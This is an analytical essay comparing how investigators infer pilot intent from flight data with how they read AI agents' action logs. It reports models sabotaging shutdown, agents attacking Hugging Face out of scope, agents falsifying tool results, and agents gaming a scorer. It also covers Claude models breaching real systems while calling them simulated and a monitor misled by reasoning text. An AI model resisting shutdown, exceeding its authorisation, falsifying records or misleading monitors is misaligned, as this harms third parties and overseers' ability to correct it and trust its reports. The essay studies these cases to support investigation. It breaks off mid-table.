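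Treating unanswered calls as independent evidence can greatly overstate the odds that a crash was deliberate. Suppose a pilot who means to crash never answers, and in accidental crashes the pilot fails to answer one time in ten, always because he has collapsed. One unanswered call then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of a deliberate crash. Multiplying the ratios for three calls as if they were independent gives 1,000, which turns prior odds of 1 to 50 into 20 to 1. But a pilot who collapsed before the first call will miss all three, so the probability of three unanswered calls in an accidental crash is still one in ten. The ratio is therefore still 10, and the correct odds are 1 to 5.

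The general rule is to multiply the likelihood ratio for the first piece of evidence by the ratio for the second *given the first*. In the Germanwings case, a fifteenth unanswered call added little, because a pilot who had collapsed and missed the earlier calls would have missed that one too. A change in target speed added much more, because a collapsed pilot could not have turned the knob.

### Knowing how the flight ended

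Everyone who reads an accident report knows that the aircraft crashed. Knowing an outcome can make it seem more likely in retrospect, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. People who had been told that one outcome had occurred rated it more likely than people who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

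Hindsight can inflate a likelihood ratio in two ways. An analyst who believes that a pilot meant to crash tends to see each action as what such a pilot would do, so he sets the probability of the evidence under intent too high. He has seldom checked how often pilots do the same thing on flights that end normally, so he sets the probability under innocence too low. Suppose that the ratio of 200 came from seeing the altitude setting in 40% of deliberate crashes and in one accidental crash in 500. If hindsight leads him to lower the second figure to one in 5,000, the ratio becomes 2,000 and the odds rise from 6 to 1 to 60 to 1 without any new evidence.

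The evidence from the Germanwings outbound flight is open to hindsight bias, because nobody would have searched its data for a rehearsal if the return flight had landed safely. The same bias could easily have made innocent facts about Air France 447 look deliberate. Before the autopilot disconnected, the pilot flying had wanted to climb, and the captain had left the cockpit. If investigators had concluded that the crash was intentional, they could have described the wish to climb as preparation and the captain's absence as opportunity.

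BEA's comparison with 13 other crews is a partial remedy, since it shows what pilots do when they have no wish to crash. In a stricter test, analysts would try to pick out the deliberate acts from recordings that stop before the outcome is clear, mixed with recordings from uneventful flights. The test would also show whether analysts agree on what counts as a preparatory act, which is assumed in the table.

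### A case without an answer: Air India 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787-8 bound for London Gatwick crashed less than a minute after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. It is a useful test because the official investigation has not yet explained it, so no official conclusion can influence how the signatures are read.

India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published its preliminary findings a month later. The foreword to the AAIB's *Preliminary Report* describes the information as subject to change, and Fortune (2025) noted that the report drew no conclusions and assigned no blame. No final report had appeared by mid-November 2026. On 18 November, the government's lawyer told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stage and asked for two to three more weeks, according to Business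 Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026).

The aircraft left the ground at 08:08:39 UTC and reached its highest recorded speed, 180 knots, three seconds later. Immediately afterwards, according to the account repeated by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the two engines' fuel switches went from RUN to CUTOFF about a second apart. Both engines began to lose speed. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other answers that he did not.

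The first switch went back to run at 08:08:52, and the second followed within seconds. One engine began to recover and the other relit without regaining speed before the recording stopped, as Ryan (2026), in *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed*, summarises the findings. The first officer was flying and the captain was monitoring. The AAIB has not identified which pilot asked the question or published a full transcript, according to The News Minute's *Why did you cut off fuel?*

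The five signatures help very little here. The AAIB has reported no preparatory act. Smoothness can't be measured on a switch with two positions. Persistence, if anything, suggests there was no plan to crash, because somebody restored the fuel within about ten seconds. But the recorder does not identify who moved a switch, so one pilot may have corrected himself or undone what the other had done. For the same reason, nobody can say whether the actions served one person's goal. Both pilots were in the cockpit and talking, but a one-line denial is consistent with an honest pilot, a dishonest one, or one who acted out of habit without noticing.

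The one-second interval is also limited evidence. It fits a person moving one switch and then the other, but it doesn't establish that a person moved them, or why. If the recorder sampled each switch once a second, the true interval could have been anywhere from almost zero to almost two seconds.

#### What the switch tests cover

The switches are hard to move by accident. *Indien* (2026), an article on the German aviation site aero.de, explains that a pilot has to pull each one up before moving it, and that brackets on either side protect them from accidental contact. It also reports that Bryan Bedford, head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said in July 2025 that he was very sure there had been no mechanical problem with the fuel control unit, and that he ruled out an inadvertent movement. The FAA is not the investigating authority, and the AAIB has not adopted either conclusion.

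The pull-up action protects a switch only if its locking feature works. In 2018 the FAA warned in a bulletin that the feature could be disengaged on some switches. Ryan reports that Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections, because they were not mandatory. The airline later inspected the switches on its Boeing 787 and 737 fleets and found no problems.

In late July 2026, several news outlets reported that investigators had cleared the fuel switch on the crashed aircraft. Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) and the opening of IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) applied a statement by the junior aviation minister, Murlidhar Mohol, to flight 171, but his written reply to parliament seems to have concerned another aircraft. The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026)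 traces the test to a 787 that flew from London to Bengaluru on 2 February 2026, after which a pilot reported a defect in a fuel switch. India's aviation regulator then asked Boeing to examine the locking mechanism in Seattle. Later in its text, the IANS report also links the tests to a grounding in February.

Boeing found "no abnormality" in the switch, including the notches that hold it in position, and was still inspecting the complete thrust control module. This finding removes one reason to suspect the design, but it is weak evidence about a different switch on an aircraft that crashed eight months earlier. Even if the crashed aircraft's own switches showed no defect, a pilot might have moved them on purpose or by mistake, out of habit, or an electrical fault might have produced a false signal.

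#### The pilots' federation's objections

The Federation of Indian Pilots, which represents about 6,000 pilots, thinks the engines failed first. Chitra's *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash* describes ten runs that the federation commissioned in a Level D 787 simulator in Europe. The argument starts from the preliminary report's timeline, in which the core of each engine had slowed below its minimum idle speed by about 08:08:47. Engineers told Chitra that neither engine could have relit after the switches went back to run at 08:08:52. The auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail, needed almost another minute to start, and the emergency turbine that drops into the airstream could not spin the engine cores at that speed.

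The federation concluded that the engines' own computers must have commanded the relight earlier, between 08:08:45 and 08:08:50. On this account, the switches stayed at run for the first 11 seconds of the flight, and the crew touched them only when trying to restart the engines. This alternative is coherent because Boeing's drill for losing both engines includes moving the fuel switches to cutoff and back to run. If the federation is right, the pilots made deliberate inputs to save the aircraft.

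The preliminary report has both switches at cutoff within a few seconds of 08:08:42, so the federation's timeline requires the recorded switch positions to be wrong. A simulator cannot show that, for the same reason that it could not rule out an unforeseen fault on LAM 470. The AAIB also described one engine that had only begun to recover and another that could not regain speed, rather than a successful restart. That is roughly what a relight attempted too late might look like.

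The exchange between the pilots doesn't settle the matter. A pilot who had just moved the switches as part of a drill would have little reason to deny it. But if both engines had failed on their own, one pilot might wrongly assume that the other had cut off the fuel, and the denial would be true. The preliminary report summarizes the conversation without giving its exact time, so readers cannot tell whether the question came before or after the engines began to slow.

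The federation and the captain's father have asked the Supreme Court for an independent investigation. The petitioners also complain that the preliminary report concentrated on the pilots' actions without conclusive evidence, according to Roy's *Air India crash probe nearing completion*. The complaint is fair as a criticism of how people have read the report, because two switch movements and one paraphrased exchange can easily lead readers to a conclusion about the crew. The report did not establish what moved the switches. In July 2026 the government said that four simulation tests had been done at a petitioner's request and that the federation could send its material to the AAIB, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). The federation asked for a technical hearing the following month, according to Free Press Journal's *Pilots' Association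 Seeks Consideration Of Technical Inputs, Personal Hearing*.

Outsiders cannot check the exchange, because the AAIB says Indian law forbids it to release the cockpit recording. The most useful evidence it could publish is probably the engine data, timed on the same clock as the switch data. If fuel flow and engine speed fell before either switch moved, the federation's account would be much stronger. If they fell just afterwards, as the preliminary wording implies, the cutoff signals came first, and investigators would still have to find out whether a person caused them and, if so, what that person intended.

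## How investigators have read the logs of AI agents since 2025

Outsiders cannot settle what happened on Air India 171 because they have neither the cockpit recording nor the full engine data. Investigators of AI agents often have much more to read, sometimes including every command, every result and long stretches of reasoning text, and they can often rerun the same model under changed conditions. But they still have to infer what the agent was trying to do. In July 2025, for example, researchers began to disagree about why some models had sabotaged their own shutdown.

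### The shutdown dispute

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave each model a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the mechanism in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

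The models' resistance to shutdown looks like self-preservation, but they had also been told to finish the problems, and they could not do both. Palisade tried to remove the conflict by rewording the instruction in four ways, and resistance fell but did not disappear. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of tests after Palisade had told it to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". In another test, Palisade told the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. All the models it tested then resisted more, which is consistent with a survival drive, although Palisade thought they had probably recognised the situation as fictional.

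Palisade could see the OpenAI models' commands but not their chain of thought, which OpenAI did not release, so Palisade asked the models afterwards to explain their actions. Many admitted the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. One claimed to have "followed the developer instructions to override shutdown", although Palisade had told it to do the opposite.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, could read the reasoning text of their company's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they rebuilt the experiment and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for another problem, which triggered the shutdown.

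| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

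Gemini's 93% is the share of runs that failed a strict test, not the share in which it sabotaged the shutdown. A model also failed if it first tried to save its answers or read the shutdown script. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in more than 500 runs.

The last row is the best test of a survival drive, because such a drive would still give a model a reason to resist shutdown after finishing its work, whereas a drive to finish the work would not. The clarified instruction is weaker evidence, because a model with a mild preference for staying on might still obey a clear order. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accepted that their results did not rule out such a preference.

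Gemini's reasoning text also supported the simpler explanation. When Gemini did not comply despite a warning, it wrote that it needed to complete the task or avoid losing its progress. An automated judge, whose work the researchers checked on a sample, found that in 89% of these runs the text also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. The researchers concluded that the experiment was evidence of "accident risk", meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended, but not strong evidence of misalignment, which they defined as a model pursuing its own agenda. This conclusion suits a developer testing its own model, but outsiders could repeat the runs on o3 and o4-mini.

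While Rajamanoharan and Nanda were preparing their post, Palisade published a follow-up study in which clearer instructions did not completely remove the resistance. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the experiment and confirmed that it worked less well. The two groups agreed that the wording had a large effect and disagreed mainly about how much resistance was left. Palisade has since agreed that the behaviour came largely from a drive to finish the task, and says it never claimed a survival motive.

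One reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that a model which works out that shutdown would stop it from finishing, and acts on that, is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers. The reader argued that a clear instruction fixes one case but leaves that reasoning in place. One of the authors replied that a goal a user sets in a single conversation is much easier to control than one the model carries between conversations. Another reader doubted that the warning had been ambiguous, arguing that people taking a quiz don't hide their pen when told to let a visitor take it. The authors thought an escape room was a better comparison, since Gemini often took the warning for part of the game.

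*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but suggests that most of Palisade's results for twelve other models are evidence against widespread resistance.

A reader of Palisade's post tested a more specific explanation, that the models behave as if someone were going to grade the run. The reader rewrote the prompt so that the model would earn its points by shutting down once the notice came. Codex-mini then avoided shutdown in 1 run out of 100, and o3 in none. Adding a line like Palisade's "never run again" warning hardly changed these results. The codex-mini result is weaker evidence because the reader had adjusted the prompt partly by trying it on that model, but not on o3.

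### The agents that wanted to understand their scoring

Grading was also central to a much larger incident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

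OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate, and they spent six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

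Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR came to think that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark scored them. Its reasons come partly from what the agents had done before the attack:

1. Between 30% and 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve through the specified flaw, by the benchmark authors' own estimate. Many of the agents on the board had such a task and were confident that it was impossible.
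2. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct final answer to any task without solving it.
3. They held back from submitting it, because they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the answer in an unintended way.
4. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began on 11 July, most of the activity on the board went into ways of getting a forbidden answer past this scorer.

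The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Their mistake helps to identify their motive, because an agent that has the answer and keeps working must be after something else. A worked solution might still have been useful to them, so theft remained a plausible second motive.

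The investigators also had AI analysts read the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined the attack around the peak of recruitment, and label the reasons the agents gave for joining. The analysts found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. Most agents expressed both motives, so these counts do little to show which mattered more. When the analysts had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warned that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they did not have time to check the labels in detail. The agents' conduct before the attack is probably better evidence of their motives.

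One agent that coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its own benchmark tasks. When other agents looked and found no connection, it seemed to abandon the attack. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

Confusion about the rules does not explain the break-in, because the instructions limited each agent to the specified flaw and agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. None of them alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found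 at most six that had considered it.

Obedience to other agents is harder to rule out. Agents on the board gave one another assignments, and a quarter of the 100 agents in the sample had joined at least partly because of an assignment. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had sometimes rewarded the models for collaborating, so they may have treated these messages as instructions. The questions OpenAI allowed METR to investigate did not include the effects of training.

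The agents also tampered with the evidence, falsifying tool results in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases the investigators saw were small and easy to spot, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that more skilful tampering would have been harder to find. In their reasoning text, the agents discussed fooling the automated scorer but rarely discussed fooling people. The clearest examples of fooling people included a malicious code submission with a harmless-sounding description. On this evidence, the agents meant to break in and knew they had no permission, but they used Hugging Face to get a better score and had no apparent wish to damage it.

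#### How independent the inquiry was

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the seven questions, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it, so they could not test their reading of its motives by running it again. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although the same model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that its analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in question, and in one case did not state explicitly that an agent had behaved deceptively.

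Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, discussed how independent the investigation was. One wrote that nobody in another industry would call such an inquiry independent. Another argued that using an involved model as the analyst would fail badly if the models were working together against their developers. A third pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back for more data. METR accepted no payment but did accept free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. METR also says in its report that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

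OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's investigators had not seen it beforehand, so their report does not confirm it.

### Anthropic's second look at its own models

On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 runs, Anthropic described three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. Each model had to find information hidden on a target machine and was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic thought at the time that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models had regularly called the real internet a simulation.

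In September Anthropic revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had to distinguish between a model that was honestly mistaken, one that read the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and one that knew the systems were real but wrote otherwise.

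In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic first checked whether the evidence had been too unclear for the model to recognise that the systems were real. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by clear recognition of such evidence. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so during the task.

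Anthropic then tested whether the stated belief caused the behaviour. It edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the target system was real, and let the model continue. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. If it had gone ahead only because it thought nothing was at stake, it should have done so less often after the edit.

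When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder of which systems were in scope made the model stop in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs what it has been told.

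It is less clear whether Mythos 5 had relevant information that it left out of what it wrote. Its answers acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note (27%, against 13%). Tools for reading the model's internal activity found some hints of unstated doubt, but Anthropic called them inconclusive.

An internal research model made a different mistake. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It broke into an outside system, but later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. That looks like an honest error followed by a correction, though the correction was partly luck. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It never did so when a fictional company's name replaced the real one, so the real name had some effect.

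Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company, whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, was part of the exercise. Anthropic used reruns to test this assumption separately from whether the company was real. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, and the model still engaged with the company's system in about two-thirds of runs. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, mostly reading without changing anything, and a direct message from the operator stopped the engagement completely. Opus 4.7 was therefore mistaken about permission, and it questioned whether it was authorised in only 1.5% of the reruns.

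### Recklessness, between confusion and intent

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It still called the behaviour misaligned because the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it named biased reasoning, and had kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm, which it named recklessness.

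The models' lack of concealment is only weak evidence in their favour. Hiding an act suggests that the agent knew it was forbidden, but an agent may act openly either because it thinks it is in an exercise or because it is indifferent to the consequences.

Anthropic also uses "misaligned" more broadly than Google DeepMind does. The definition in the shutdown study requires a model to be pursuing its own agenda, and none of the Claude models appeared to be doing that. Conduct that Anthropic calls misaligned could therefore count as an accident under Google DeepMind's definition. A reader comparing the two companies' verdicts needs to look at what each model did when the researchers changed its instructions or its evidence.

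In ordinary legal usage, people are reckless if they see a serious risk of harm and take it without good reason, even though they do not want the harm. Investigators can therefore test for recklessness as well as confusion and intent. They would expect a confused agent to change course when it gets better evidence, and an agent that wants to do harm to carry on even when it is certain that the harm is real. A reckless agent carries on while the harm is only possible, but may stop once the harm is certain or somebody forbids the act.

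Mythos 5 fits the reckless pattern best, because it went ahead about as often after acknowledging that the target might be real as it did otherwise. Opus 4.7 is closer to legal negligence, since it almost never considered whether it might lack permission. The fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, is milder still, because the model accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried eight times to abandon the task, and broke into an outside system only after a fault in the test software had kept it from quitting.

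Part of the bias has an innocent explanation. Anthropic trains its models largely in simulated settings, so "this is a simulation" is usually a correct guess. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. This could explain where the belief came from, but not why the model went ahead in the runs where it had just written that the target might be real. The reruns also have a weakness, because they start partway through a transcript in which the model has already left its intended environment, so they may partly measure the model continuing what it was already doing.

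Anthropic was investigating its own product. It selected the moments to rerun, wrote the edits and used language models to grade most of the results. The revised finding is more damaging to the company than the July one, which makes it somewhat easier to believe. Anthropic also admitted that dropping some alignment exercises from Mythos 5's training had been a mistake. Its conclusion that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment is more favorable to the company, and nobody outside Anthropic had checked that conclusion when it was published. Anthropic had agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, for a separate investigation of all four incidents.

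### The records an inquiry needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend recording all of an agent's inputs and outputs, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's original request and the results that tools return. If a system contains several models or other components, each should have its own log so that investigators can work out which contributed to the incident.

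Investigators need the exact wording of an agent's instructions. In the Google DeepMind experiment, a few added sentences raised immediate compliance from 7% to 100%, so investigators could not have explained the agent's behavior from a summary of its instructions. They also need to know how the agent's environment was actually set up. Anthropic wrote in its prompts that there was no internet access, and investigators could learn that this was false only from the network configuration.

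The log has to be kept where the agent cannot alter it. METR could not completely rule out that agents had altered records without leaving a trace. System resets had also erased small parts of many transcripts. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so that the investigators could test their method.

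Reasoning text should be stored separately so that investigators can read the commands without it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could read the model's reasoning, because repeated claims in the reasoning that everything was simulated misled the monitor. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

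Investigators may also need access to the model itself. Anthropic got its most informative results by running its models again, whereas METR could not rerun the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Deactivating a model after a serious incident is an understandable precaution, but a developer could instead keep it secured and let investigators use it under supervision.

How long developers keep logs affects which incidents anyone can investigate. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even if nobody has reported one. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after six months, it probably would never have found the incident.

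Logs can contain personal information, so Ezell and colleagues would allow redacted versions in an incident report, with fuller ones available to investigators if the case deserves a closer look. That leaves the developer holding the complete logs. The Decoder reported that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the motives behind the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. In both 2026 investigations, outsiders got access because the company agreed to give it.

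## Which flight-data signatures have counterparts in AI action logs

Each pilot-input signature in the table has a counterpart in an AI agent's actions, which an investigator can look for given a complete log and access to the model. But each counterpart also has an innocent explanation, which is often more common among agents than among pilots. This mapping is based on the cases, but none of the investigators proposed it.

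| Signature | Pattern in an action log | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence against warnings | Repeated attempts after refusals or errors | Training rewards trying again | Give a clearer warning, or permission to quit |
| Preparatory acts | Accounts, passwords or access the task did not need | Over-thorough setup | Make the later act impossible and see whether the steps remain |
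| Silence | A report that omits or misstates an act | A mistake, lost context or a short summary | See whether harmful acts go missing more often than harmless ones |
| Missing alarm | No error or instruction that accounts for the act | A cause the log did not capture | Replay the exact inputs |
| Smooth or erratic inputs | The same act, or different acts, across reruns | A fixed misunderstanding | Correct the suspected misunderstanding and rerun |

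### Repeated attempts after a refusal

Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for finishing tasks. Retrying after an error is often the right response, because servers time out and programs rarely work the first time. Harmless agents therefore retry often too, so the number of retries alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Whether the agent registered the warning matters more. A good log contains the exact text the model received, so investigators are better placed than BEA, which had to reconstruct what the Air France pilot's display showed. The exception is a long run, in which the software may replace older text with a summary (called compaction) that omits the warning.

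Anthropic paused the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88% soon after the model had settled on its plan, fell to almost zero after the first compaction, and jumped to about 40% after the second. An investigator who wants to know what the agent "knew" at a given moment therefore needs the compaction summaries as well as the original messages.

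The chain of thought may also show that the model noticed a warning. When Mythos 5 reached the public repository's registration page, it wrote that the bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it reasoned that uploading to the real repository would be wrong, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation despite the evidence it had noticed.

The next check is to change the warning. Anthropic's reminder about which systems were in scope became much less effective within three of Mythos 5's own turns. Most of the drop came after a single turn, when the share of reruns that stopped fell from 90% to 55%. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. So an agent that continues three turns after a reminder has not necessarily rejected it, since the same model would probably have obeyed a fresh one.

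Another useful test is whether a model still persists when it is allowed to quit. When Anthropic's internal research model found that its target had shut down, it went looking for the target and ended up attacking strangers' systems. Anthropic then rewrote the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty. In every rerun, it gave up within four turns of finding that the target had shut down. The model seems to have persisted in the original run largely because it had no accepted way to stop.

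### Steps that are useful later

An agent may create an account, copy a password, widen its own permissions or schedule a program to run overnight. Any of these could be a preparatory act, but agents also collect tools and access they never use.

The Mythos 5 run shows how hard the definition is to apply. At around action 70, the model committed to publishing the package. It then spent hundreds of actions looking for an email provider that the repository would accept and a phone number to register with, and published at around action 1,400. When Anthropic interrupted the run early on and asked why it was continuing, the model answered that registering a throwaway account was not itself the harmful act. The account's only purpose was to make the upload possible, so registering it was preparation in the ordinary sense. But the upload was a way of solving the assigned exercise, so the preparation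 is good evidence that the model had a plan but poor evidence that it had any aim beyond the task.

METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about agents more generally. Agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

An investigator can test a suspected preparatory act, such as creating an account, by rerunning the task with the later act made impossible or pointless. If the agent still creates the account, it probably does so out of habit. If it doesn't, the account was probably for the later act, though the investigator still has to work out what that act was for.

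The steps may also be in an earlier session, as the Germanwings altitude selections were in an earlier flight. Unlike a pilot, an agent usually begins a session with no memory of the last one, so anything that connects the two has to be stored, for example in a notes file, an account or a saved password. An investigator can start from the harmful act, list what it depended on, and search older logs for the session that created each item. The search also has to cover other agents, because different copies of a model can divide the work.

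A connection between sessions shows only that the earlier step helped the later one. Suppose an agent saves a password on Monday because a task needs it, and an agent on Thursday finds the file and misuses it. Deleting the file before a rerun might well prevent the misuse, but Monday's agent would still have done nothing suspicious. Evidence of its purpose has to come from Monday's log and from how often agents save passwords when nothing bad follows. The four Claude incidents offer no clear example, because three were single runs and the other consisted of four separate runs of the same test.

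### What the agent leaves out

An agent's report that omits or misstates what it did is the counterpart to an unanswered radio call. An investigator can compare the report with the commands line by line, which is a stronger check than any available for LAM 470 or Germanwings 9525, because nobody in either cockpit gave an account.

An omission from an agent's report can have several ordinary explanations. The user may have asked for a two-sentence summary, compaction may have removed the event from the agent's context, or the agent may not have considered it important. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises an experiment in which a model wrote favourable comments about its employer and later failed to list this among the unethical requests it had received. The experimenters called the omission spontaneous deception, but the model may never have considered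 the request unethical.

An investigator can check whether an agent's summary omits harmful commands more often than routine ones. An agent that leaves out 30% of its routine commands and 95% of its harmful ones is treating the harmful ones differently, while one that leaves out 30% of each has just written a short summary. The investigator can also ask for a complete list of commands and vary who the agent thinks will read it.

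Summerfield and colleagues point out that a false statement is deceptive only if the agent has an accurate picture while it gives somebody else a false one. An agent that reports "all tests passed" after misreading the results is wrong but not deceptive. Altering a record is harder to explain as a mistake, so the falsified tool results that Wijk and colleagues found in the Hugging Face incident are stronger evidence of deception than an incomplete summary would have been.

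### When nothing in the log explains the act

On LAM 470, investigators inferred that a person had switched off the autothrottle because a failure would have triggered a caution. The matching argument about an agent is that if no error, instruction or tool result in the log explains a harmful command, the command must have come from the model's own aims.

The lack of an error message in an AI action log does almost nothing to rule out confusion. Aircraft engineers list the ways an autothrottle can fail and connect many of them to an alert. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and a model that misreads its instructions triggers no alert.

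An action log does more to rule out an outside cause, provided that it is complete. An agent can pick up an instruction from a web page, a file, another agent's message or the developer's standing instructions. If the log omits any of these, an act may look spontaneous when somebody in effect ordered it. Checking transcripts at random, as Wijk and colleagues did, is a good way to look for such gaps.

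An investigator can then replay the exact recorded inputs. If the act recurs often, those inputs and the model are enough to produce it without a hidden instruction. If it never recurs, the recorded inputs may be incomplete, or the act may be rare. A standard rule of thumb is that if an event doesn't appear in *n* independent runs, the upper limit of its true rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 500 reruns without the act, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 cases in a million runs.

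### Bias and variance across reruns

Smoothness did little to separate the three flights, partly because an autopilot flew two of them. It is no more useful in a single action log, since an agent can carry out a mistaken plan smoothly. But investigators can rerun an agent to see whether it does the same thing each time, which they cannot do with a pilot.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure this. They ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by being a "hot mess" whose failures follow no pattern. They run a model many times on the same task, compare the results with the intended one, and split the error in two:

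error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the intended behaviour. Variance measures how widely individual runs scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the error incoherence:

error incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means that the model errs in the same way every time, and a value of 1 means that its errors cancel out on average.

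Three hypothetical agents have to run a software test on a server they cannot access. The right response is to report the problem, rather than use a colleague's password or delete the test. Each agent gets ten runs.

| Agent | Reports the problem | Uses the password | Deletes the test | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
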